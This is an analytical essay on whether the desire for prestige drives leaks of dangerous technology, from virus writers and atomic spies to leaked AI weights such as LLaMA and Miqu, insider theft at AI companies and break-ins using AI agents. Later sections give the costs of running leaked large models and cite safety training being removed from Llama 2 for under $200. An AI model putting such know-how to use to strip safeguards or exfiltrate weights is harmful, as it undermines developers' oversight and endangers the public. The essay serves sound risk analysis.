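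These players seem to have wanted to be right, and to have other enthusiasts see that they were right. They had very little to gain compared with the possible penalties. The cases matter because they show that some people will risk prison for a few minutes of admiration from strangers, which a developer might not expect.

The Discord and *War Thunder* leakers gave out pages, however, while a leak of an assembler or an AI would have to be nearly complete to be useful. An employee could win an argument about an AI system by posting a screenshot or a page of test results, or impress friends with an assembler by making something remarkable with it. Copying an enormous file of weights out of a guarded network would take more effort and would hardly impress the friends more. Prestige of this kind probably causes many small leaks for each complete one.

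### Virus writers who publish but do not infect

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote a warning from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that releasing something that copies itself "apparently is irresistible to a certain personality type". The center cited the large number of computer viruses as evidence and feared that hobbyists would release many modified versions of grey goo.

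But Freitas and Merkle's footnote to this warning complicates it. The footnote draws on the journalist Clive Thompson, who had spent time with virus writers and found that the most skilled ones posted their code on websites, often with a detailed explanation of how it worked, but did not spread it themselves. Some wrote their viruses on a computer with no internet connection, and some emailed each new virus to antivirus companies so they could block it if anyone else spread it.

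The infections came largely from "script kiddies", young people who could not write a virus themselves. They downloaded one, claimed to be its author and released it. Thompson also met an Austrian programmer called Mario, who had published a program that produced destructive software. Thompson only had to name his creation and select the damage he wanted, such as erasing a hard drive. The program displayed a warning that spreading the result was illegal.

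The skilled virus writers could earn respect from people who understood their code without infecting anybody, which shows that a person can get credit for a dangerous thing without using it. That is encouraging if the fear is that an assembler's inventor would release a swarm to become famous. It's much less so if the fear is a leak of the plans, because the virus writers did publish their code, and strangers then released the viruses. Nobody can reverse the publication of an assembler design or model weights.

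A safer way to show off would be to let a few respected experts inspect the machine, or test the AI through structured access, and then vouch for the achievement. This would satisfy the inventors more than it would satisfy an employee whose name is not on the result or an outsider with nothing of their own to show.

### The rogue programmer

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, describes the Rogue Programmer problem, a danger that comes from the race to be first. In it, a single amoral, misguided, naive or malevolent person makes the last advance needed for human-level AI. That person would not need to be a genius, because other people would have published most of the pieces. The rogue programmer would combine them, ignoring any limits the contributors had agreed on, and claim the result.

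Carlson supports this with two recent examples. One is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who used freely available gene-editing methods on human embryos despite other scientists' public objections. Carlson attributes this to ambition and a desire for money. The other is a programmer whose robot had received Saudi Arabian citizenship, and who predicted that it would reach human-level intelligence within five to ten years. Carlson supposes he would combine other people's innovations to "achieve and claim the first human-level AI".

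The gene-editing case does show that someone may use other people's open research to do something most of them oppose. In November 2018, the scientist announced the birth of twin girls with a set of promotional videos, apparently expecting acclaim. Instead, scientists in China and abroad condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The expectation of acclaim can motivate someone even if the acclaim never comes. If many people are tempted, the one who most overestimates the acclaim is the most likely to act, just as the most optimistic person is in the unilateralist's curse.

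The robot case is much weaker because it consists of a bold prediction and Carlson's guess about what the programmer would do next. Carlson also concedes that large groups produce achievements on this scale, and that each apparent leap depends on a long series of earlier contributions. The problem arises only if the field is already one small step from the goal. Even then, the last step in AI may need far more computing power than one person can get.

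The rogue programmer could win credit for the first human-level AI without releasing it, by giving a convincing demonstration and keeping the weights. Anyone who hoped to profit would have good reason to do this. So prestige is a better explanation of why somebody might build human-level AI recklessly than of why it would leak. Carlson proposes controlling access to important components with licences recorded on a blockchain, a shared database that is hard to alter. That might slow down someone assembling other people's work, but it would not stop a finished file from spreading once an authorised user had copied it.

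### The conflict between fame and safety

Anyone who wants public credit for a crime has an obvious problem, because the police can read the credit too. Suppose that a person values fame at R and the punishment would cost them L, on the same scale. Let c be the chance that the world learns who released the file, and assume for simplicity that this brings both the fame and the punishment. The expected gain is:

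c × R − c × L = c × (R − L)

Covering one's tracks lowers c, the chance of being identified, which reduces both the expected fame and the expected punishment. If the punishment outweighs the fame, no amount of secrecy makes the release worthwhile.

Someone who acts from conscience gets the benefit they care about, B, whether or not anybody learns their name, so their expected gain is B − c × L. Suppose R and B are both 10 and L is 30. If discovery is certain, each person expects a loss of 20. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the person who wants fame still expects a loss of 2, while the person acting from conscience expects a gain of 7. Newspapers' anonymous tip lines, which Wilder lists among the new opportunities for leakers, therefore help people who leak from conscience far more than those who want fame.

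Confiding in a few friends avoids the problem for a while. They know who deserves the credit and the authorities do not, so the person again expects a gain of 7 at a 10% chance of discovery. That chance grows as friends repost the material, and at 50% the same person expects a loss of 5. This is roughly what happened to Teixeira. His lawyers had asked for a sentence of 11 years, and the judge gave him 15.

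A pseudonym is another partial solution. The inventor of bitcoin is famous as Satoshi Nakamoto, though nobody has reliably identified who used that name. A hacker who posted stolen weights could also build a reputation under an online handle and use a cryptographic signature to prevent impostors from claiming it. An insider would find this harder, because a company can list everyone who had access to a file, and the more the leaker boasts, the more the company can narrow that list. Someone can also accept being named and flee abroad. Edward Snowden identified himself within days of the first newspaper reports about his documents, and has lived in Russia since 2013.

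Herbig's figures suggest that people who are caught spying face real penalties. Of those who began since 1990, only 4% received no prison sentence, although the most common term was between one and five years. Most of them (68%) were also paid nothing.

A company employee also has money to lose. Staff at a successful start-up may hold shares worth more than years of salary, and giving the product to every competitor could wipe out much of their value. This should strongly deter people who expect to stay and grow rich. The deterrent is weaker for someone who has already left, has sold their shares or believes the company is about to do something terrible. Neither the open-source surveys nor Herbig's files measure how much the risk of losing money deters people.

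Colleagues' disapproval could matter more than either, because it removes the reward. A researcher who wants colleagues' respect has nothing to gain from a leak if everyone in the laboratory regards it as a betrayal. But a leaker can seek admiration elsewhere, such as on a forum where people think that all AI should be free.

All this assumes that the leaker thinks about the consequences. Wilder argues that immature people may not weigh them at all, because what they do online does not seem quite real to them. If she is right, the people most attracted by praise may also be the hardest to deter.

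### Which releases does prestige explain?

Prestige is the best explanation for open release. Scientists and programmers who publish their own work get credit for it, run little legal risk and belong to communities that approve of publishing. If the first assembler came from a university laboratory, its makers might publish the design to claim scientific priority, as scientists ordinarily do, and no leaker would be needed. A company or government project would be different, because its pay and rules reward secrecy.

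Prestige also explains boastful leaks to small groups, for which the Teixeira and *War Thunder* cases are direct evidence. Such a leak could do great harm if it included the whole design, but most people showing off have no reason to share that much. A hacker could also plausibly steal the files and post them under a handle to get credit for the skill the break-in took, although a thief skilled enough to take something so valuable could probably sell it.

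Prestige poorly explains the case that the argument most needs, in which an insider deliberately gives the complete secret to the public. That person risks prison, loses their income and gets no credit for making the technology. Conscience and ideology explain it better, because people with these motives value the release itself. Daniel Ellsberg wanted to help end a war, and he first tried to pass his documents to members of Congress, which would have brought him much less attention than the *New York Times* did. A third of the developers Lakhani and Wolf surveyed gave belief in open code as one of their main reasons for contributing, three times as many as gave their reputation in the community. An employee who held that belief and came to think that no single company should control human-level AI would have as strong a motive to release it anonymously as under their own name.

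A grievance can also be enough by itself, since a dismissed employee may care only about hurting the company. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 27 of the 209 offenders Herbig studied, and recognition for two. Someone who wants money has a reason to avoid a public release, because a secret is worth most to a buyer who can keep it from everyone else. Someone loyal to a foreign government usually has a reason to avoid one too. In both cases, the technology would reach one or two rivals but not the public.

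Vanity may still persuade someone who already has another reason to release the secret. Recognition was a motive for about a quarter of Herbig's most recent group, but nearly always a secondary one. An employee who half believes that the weights should be public, and resents a manager, might be more willing to act after imagining the reaction online. The chance of a release therefore depends on how many insiders have a cause or a grudge, and prestige probably raises that chance somewhat. Without such insiders, the hope of admiration alone would be a weak reason to expect the whole design to come out.

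## Would leaked plans be enough to build the thing?

Even if somebody releases the complete design, the first developer keeps its monopoly until a recipient makes the design work. That delay has varied widely when weapon plans have got out before. The Soviet Union took four years to turn stolen plans into an atomic bomb, while hobbyists were printing a plastic pistol within weeks of the release of its plans in 2013.

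### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Nazi Germany and a committed communist, helped design the American plutonium bomb and in 1945 gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of it. Theodore Hall, another communist physicist at Los Alamos, had contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, when he was 19. He later said he had feared what might happen if only the United States had the bomb. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but according to an official history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, it was an important supplement to Fuchs's material and confirmation of it.

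The Soviet leadership needed the confirmation because it suspected a trick. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, already had his own bomb design under way, but he and his colleagues decided that copying the American one would be safer. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, making the copy took them four years, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project, even though Stalin gave the work enormous priority. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry and train people to run it. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the design laboratory, officials questioned the number, but he ended up needing many times that. He said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. They had more trouble with the engineering than with the nuclear physics.

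The plans did save the Soviet team some wrong turns. With Fuchs's information and a report that the US government had published in August 1945, the team could try fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. If so, the four-year project would have taken about six years without them. The historian David Holloway estimated that they saved two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, wonders whether the spies saved any time at all, since Soviet scientists spent so long checking the material, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty.

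Britain had better help than stolen plans when it built its atomic bomb. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory for copying the bomb. Fuchs was especially helpful, because spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done. The British bomb still took five years. The scientists could list its components, but they often did not know how to make them. Planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. MacKenzie notes that the work was also delayed because other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff and Britain had fewer resources for making the nuclear material.

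### Khan's centrifuges

In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan, a nationalist, took centrifuge plans home to help Pakistan catch up. He later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, at least partly for money.

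Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the centrifuge plans Khan stole slowed down the countries that received them, although people usually cite the theft as an example of how one thief can spread nuclear weapons. Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it. His copy was incomplete and inaccurate, and it did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped a plan for a simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen one, which took about six years to get right. Countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two years on average.

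The comparison somewhat understates the value of the plans, because the stolen centrifuge was a more ambitious machine and, as Montgomery points out, the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. Pakistan, Iran and Libya might have been slow with any design. But the case shows that a leak can save no time, or even cause delays, if the recipients commit to a machine that is too hard for them to build.

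Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he supplied. He apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, doubts that anyone there could have used it. Dennis recalls that Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, also bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. North Korea did better because it chose a superior centrifuge and quickly learned to make the parts itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's uranium-enrichment technology did not make that test happen any sooner.

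A shortage of materials cannot explain all of these delays. According to news reports that Dennis cites, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to obtain, for two. Yet this seems to have had little effect on how quickly Pakistan developed its own bomb.

The common design also made Khan's customers easier to catch. They all needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew which orders to look for. American and British agencies followed one shipment from the factory until the authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya in 2003. If a leaked design depends on a few unusual supplies, agencies might get a similar warning from orders for them.

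### Printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, released the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. He wanted to show that governments could not control guns once anyone could download one. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then had Wilson remove them, but by then copies were on file-sharing sites. This was an open release, since Wilson's own group had designed the gun.

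Recipients of the files needed only a printer, a few ordinary items and ammunition, but the gun they could make was a bad one. Police in the Australian state of New South Wales printed two Liberators, and one burst when they fired it. The files saved no time for most Americans, who could buy a better gun in a shop.

The FGC-9, released in 2020, was a more serious weapon. Its main designer, a German who called himself JStark, believed that everyone had a right to be armed. He designed the gun for people in countries with strict laws, so it did not need the factory-made parts that those laws control. Builders still had to find ammunition and be reasonably good with tools, but they could ask for advice in online groups. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, resistance fighters there made FGC-9s, reportedly often as a stopgap until they could get factory-made weapons. Nobody seems to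 have measured how much time the files saved them. The files probably saved someone with no experience of making guns months at least, because the designer had already been through the long trial and error.

Montgomery disagrees with a 2015 article on a *Washington Post* blog, which argued that people could already print guns and that nuclear weapons would be next. He found no evidence that 3D printing had made weapons of mass destruction more likely to spread. Files for printed centrifuge parts would be as easy to copy as files for a pistol, but using them would take a lot of skill, advanced printers and special metal powders, some of which governments already control.

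### The skill that plans leave out

The best-known explanation of why the bomb plans saved so little time is tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into writing. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a bomb depends on skill of this kind. They suggest that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers died without successors, the world would in a sense have "uninvented" the bomb. Later engineers would have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

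Even physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb underestimated how hard it would be to design. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. They heard that written specifications had never been exact enough to guarantee identical weapons, so production workers learned to work out the missing details themselves. Dennis adds that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

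If plans were most of the work, countries that started with a design should have finished much sooner than those that did not. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates:

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | Began by copying an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
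| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

France had no design to copy, yet it took no longer than Britain, which had a manual and a team of Los Alamos veterans. However, France started eight years later, when more information was public. The five countries also differed so much in wealth and industry that the table cannot show how much having a plan helped.

Some of the evidence that tacit knowledge matters is weaker than it looks. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests in 1953 failed badly because it was deliberately trying something new instead of copying a proven design. Many weapons designers were also fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise that their judgement was irreplaceable. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked,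 which would be surprising if the necessary skill were extremely hard to acquire.

The US government tested the question in the 1960s with its secret Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus, Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. Within about three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they didn't have to build the weapon, which was the step that had taken the Soviet and British teams so long.

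The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that ordinary industrial skill can replace much of the special skill they describe. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that better tools and wider access to information have already put the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, within reach of even developing countries. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier had faded by the 1970s and 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly anticipated this reply, accepting that civilian nuclear power and other military work could supply some of the relevant skill, and that a crude bomb might be simpler to make than the ones their interviewees designed.

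Dennis offers a useful compromise by calling missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as people build skill into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Similarly, a 3D printer can help someone who has never used a lathe make a gun.

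So plans spread power fastest where materials and skill are easy to get, or where someone already sells a machine that does the skilled work. The FGC-9 files met these conditions, but the bomb plans did not. But if Kemp is right about centrifuges, a leak may add little once a technology becomes easy, because people can develop it without the plans.

### Building the first assembler

Leaked plans for the first nanoassembler might not be very useful, because a drawing that shows where every atom should go does not help someone who has no machine to put the atoms there. The recipient would also need the developer's procedure for getting from crude tools to the finished machine, and each stage of it would probably depend on laboratory skill, as building the atomic bomb did. With the complete procedure, a well-equipped university group might skip years of failed experiments, but it would still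 be starting a hard laboratory programme. An individual at home would get almost nothing from the plans.

Losing a working machine would be much more serious than losing its plans. A self-copying assembler would be the extreme case of a machine that provides skill its user lacks, because its makers would have built in the ability to make more of itself. Suppose that one assembler contains a billion carbon atoms, and so weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and that the number of assemblers doubles every day. After 30 days there would be about a billion of them, weighing only about 20 millionths of a gram in total, but after about 56 days they would weigh a kilogram. By then the recipient would have a manufacturing base that the first developer might have spent decades creating.

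The machine would also be easy to smuggle, since nobody could see it. But it might be difficult to use, because it might work only in a hard vacuum or need a supply of specially prepared molecules. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has written on nanotechnology since the 1980s, proposed a "broadcast architecture" in which assemblers carry no instructions and receive each step from an outside computer. A stolen assembler of this kind would do nothing without the control software, so an insider would have to take both, and the developer could entrust them to different people. This precaution would fail if the developer sold complete desktop factories that could build other desktop factories.

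Leaked plans could also become more useful over time. If ordinary laboratories acquire most of the tools for other reasons, as Bradbury expected, the remaining steps might be few enough for a small group to follow.

### The state of nanoassembler research

Nobody is close enough to building an assembler for such a leak to be possible yet. The most detailed public plan comes from the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose long-term goal was a factory that would make products from diamond-like materials, atom by atom. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, an American non-profit, published a pathway that the collaboration describes as the first known attempt to set out comprehensively how experiments could lead directly to a working nanofactory.

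The pathway is older than that date suggests. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* dates the institute's research proposal "2008/2025" and two companion reports on the necessary laboratory tools "2009/2025" and "2010/2025", so much of the text seems to be more than fifteen years old. It is also a proposal for a research programme whose experiments are still to be done. The text is already public, so an insider could not leak it.

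Supporters of nanoassemblers still disagree about how to begin building one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, distinguished a "soft" route, which starts with biological molecules such as DNA and proteins, from a "hard" route, which uses fine microscope tips to place atoms on a surface. Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones preferred the soft route, while another physicist, Philip Moriarty, was more enthusiastic about the hard one. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), from a two-day workshop, was still comparing basic architectures, including a "molecular printer" that would position molecular blocks one at a time.

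People can move single atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 of them. But they pushed the atoms across a very cold metal surface, where the atoms were only loosely attached. An assembler would have to make strong chemical bonds in three dimensions, many millions of times, with hardly any mistakes.

The scientific doubts go beyond Smalley's objection about thick and sticky fingers. In 2005 Jones listed several problems that supporters had not solved. The surfaces of small diamond-like parts may rearrange themselves, so the parts might not keep their designed shape. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which makes precise movement difficult, and friction between so many tiny surfaces could waste a great deal of energy. A machine that works only in a perfectly clean vacuum also needs a way to let raw materials in while keeping stray molecules out. Jones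 accepts that nanomachines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but he thinks successful ones will look more like the soft, wet machinery of cells than like Drexler's rigid gears.

In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing systems might become, and it called for experiments to find out.

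The Nanofactory Collaboration bases its case for feasibility mainly on Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) and later books by Freitas and Merkle. These works are mostly theoretical. Calculations can show that a finished machine would not break any law of physics, but not whether anyone could find a practical way to build the first one. In 2026 no published experiment had come close to an assembler that could copy itself. A blueprint leaked in the next few years would therefore probably describe an unfinished research project.

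### Weights, training code and ideas

A leak of AI model weights is more like the theft of a working machine than the theft of its plans. Training has already turned the developer's computing power, data and expertise into a file, and whoever runs the file gets the results without having to understand them. In their chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into AI, because nobody can write it down as rules. Modern training gets round part of this barrier because the system learns from huge numbers of examples, and anyone with the file can then copy the resulting skill.

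The weights are not the only valuable thing that an insider could release. The recipient's position would be quite different with the training code or the ideas behind it:

| What gets out | What the recipient can do with it | Computers needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the AI, and adjust it with further training | From one server to a few dozen, for a very large model | A few capable engineers |
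| Training code | Train a similar AI, if the recipient also has suitable data | Usually thousands of AI chips for weeks or months | An experienced team, probably dozens of people |
| Research ideas | Design a better AI, or train one more cheaply | Enough for many experiments, and then for full training | Researchers who can fill in what the idea leaves out |

The leaked weights of a secret AI system might come without the software that runs them. The recipient would then have to work out how the numbers fit together, which could take skilled engineers some time. An insider who knew the system would probably take the software too, since it is tiny compared with the weights.

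Like bomb plans, training code is of little use to most people because they lack the materials, in this case thousands of chips. The code also leaves out a lot of judgement, such as which data to throw away and what to do when a training run starts to go wrong. Researchers learn this judgement by training models, and a rival laboratory would find it easier to hire one of them than to work it out from the files.

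Research ideas are the easiest thing to pass on, because an important one may fit into a short conversation. They help most when the recipient already has chips and staff. If an idea halves the computing power needed to train an advanced AI, a rival with 50,000 chips gains as much as if it had bought another 50,000, but somebody with a laptop still can't train one. Leaked ideas are therefore likely to shrink the first developer's lead without giving everyone the technology.

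### What it costs to run a large model

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in January 2026, is a good example of what recipients of a large model would need. Its weights consist of about a trillion numbers, called parameters. Moonshot stored most of them in four bits each, or half a byte, so the calculation begins with:

1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

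The actual files take up about 600 gigabytes, because some of the parameters need more than four bits. The model uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). But it uses different ones for different tokens, so all the parameters have to be in memory for the model to run fast.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. At $3 per chip per hour, a plausible price in 2026, renting the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Buying it would cost several hundred thousand dollars, plus electricity.

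Suppose this server produces 2,000 tokens a second. It could then run 40 copies of the AI at once, at 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than a person types. Each copy would cost about 60 cents an hour. If the AI were as capable as a skilled worker, that would be far below the worker's wage, and a small company or a criminal gang could afford it. Somebody who wanted only a few hours of work could rent the server for less than $100.

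People with less money can use a slower machine. In January 2025, the engineer Matthew Carrigan described a computer costing about $6,000 that could run DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, without any AI chips. It produced six to eight tokens a second. Memory prices have risen sharply since then, so it would probably cost more in 2026, but still far less than an eight-chip server.

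The first human-level AI might be much larger than Kimi K2.5. With ten times as many parameters stored in the same way, it would need about 6,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 43 H200 chips. Six servers would be enough, and they would cost about $1.3 million a year. Most individuals could not pay that for long, but any government and many thousands of companies could. If the AI had to do a lot of hidden reasoning for each answer, useful work would cost more.

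Changing an AI's behaviour can be cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using a single chip and less than $200. A trillion-parameter model would cost more to modify, but the work would still be tiny compared with the original training. Developers therefore cannot rely on trained refusals to keep an AI safe once its weights are public.

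Training a large model from scratch is much harder. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it based R1 on. At its assumed price of $2 an hour, that cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. The eight-chip server in the example would need about 40 years to supply that many chip-hours. Someone with leaked weights could therefore use and alter the AI, but usually couldn't produce its successor.

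The original developer would also keep a large advantage in any contest that depends on the total amount of work, such as designing the next AI or running a large business. If it had 100,000 of the same chips, it could run 500,000 copies of the AI while the recipient with one server ran 40. The difference would matter much less to a terrorist who needed only one competent adviser. That adviser might supply some of the skill missing from other leaked plans by watching an experiment through a camera and explaining what had gone wrong.

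## Which AI systems have leaked or been released by individuals so far?

Between 2022 and 2024, people published three notable sets of model weights without the developers' permission. By late 2026 there was no public evidence that the weights of a leading closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or its successors, had leaked. Insiders took other valuable secrets during those years, but most seem to have done so to help a rival company or start their own.

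### The weights that got out

NovelAI sold a service that generated anime-style images. In October 2022 a hacker broke into its systems, and the weights and source code soon appeared on file-sharing networks, with links on the anonymous message board 4chan. Hobbyists blended the weights into their own models, and many of the amateur anime models that became popular over the following year descended from the leaked weights. Nobody has documented a serious harm that depended on the leak. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders had used image models to make sexual images of children, but offenders did not need the leaked version because anyone could already download Stable Diffusion, the model that NovelAI had adapted.

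The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta announced it in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was probably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the files kept spreading.

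LLaMA was probably the best model that people could run for themselves, though it was not the best overall, and OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 just 11 days after the leak. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and much of the later hobbyist work on language models built on this. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, warned Meta in a letter that criminals could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment, but nobody seems to have traced a major crime to the leak. In July, about four and a half months after the leak, Meta itself openly released the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses.

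In January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model of unknown origin to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users found that it scored close to GPT-4 on some tests. Within days Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch took the leak lightly, suggesting on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company released a stronger model the next month.

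The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites LLaMA and Miqu as evidence that at least one, and "arguably two", of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. That description is generous, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before either leak.

Individuals have also published models of their own. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a small open model on more than 100 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He had bots post its output there, made a video about the stunt and released the weights. People downloaded them more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face blocked access, and more than 300 researchers and others signed a letter condemning him for deploying the bots. Kilcher used his own name and already had an audience, which is consistent with prestige being the main reason for open releases.

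In a November 2024 protest, by contrast, the protesters had no weights to release. A group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained that the company was using them for unpaid work and publicity. They put up a web page through which anyone could use the model. Because the artists had only structured access, OpenAI was able to suspend use of the model after about three hours, and the public kept only the videos it had made.

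### Insiders who took secrets elsewhere

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, committed the best-documented theft by an AI developer's employee. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models in its data centres. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

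Ding apparently wanted a better career. A young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan told potential supporters that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Publishing the files would have ruined this plan, because every competitor could then have done the same.

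In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he thought the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

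Ding's sentence matters for deterrence. He got less than a year for taking a company's secrets to build a competitor, while Jack Teixeira got 15 years for sharing government secrets with his friends. Someone thinking of copying a company's model weights might reasonably expect a punishment closer to Ding's, at least while the law treats weights as ordinary commercial property.

Other accusations remain unproven. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took confidential material about its Grok models when he accepted a job at OpenAI. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* treats the suit as an example of how vulnerable companies are to trusted staff. xAI also said that Li had sold about $7 million of its shares, which would have left him with less to lose from harming the company.

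In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

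### Accidents and break-ins

Some leaks have been accidental. In July 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a US government employee had published a key that gave access to more than 50 xAI models. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. OpenAI also briefly let some customers select unreleased models from a menu. OpenAI ended that access by correcting the menu, but Anthropic could not recover any code that people had copied.

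A more worrying case involved Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a group of unauthorised users got access in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to an AllSides article with the same title (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group had been using the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, so curiosity seems the most likely motive. The users never had the weights, and Anthropic could in principle shut them out, although both headlines call this a leak of the model.

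Outsiders have also broken into developers' systems and then told the companies. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. In October a start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic. Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days, but its AI agents succeeded in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached some sales, personnel and IT systems but no source code or weights. Neither firm published what it found, but a hacker who wanted to leak such material could use similar tools. The risk from outsiders may grow as AI improves, unless developers use the same tools to find the flaws first.

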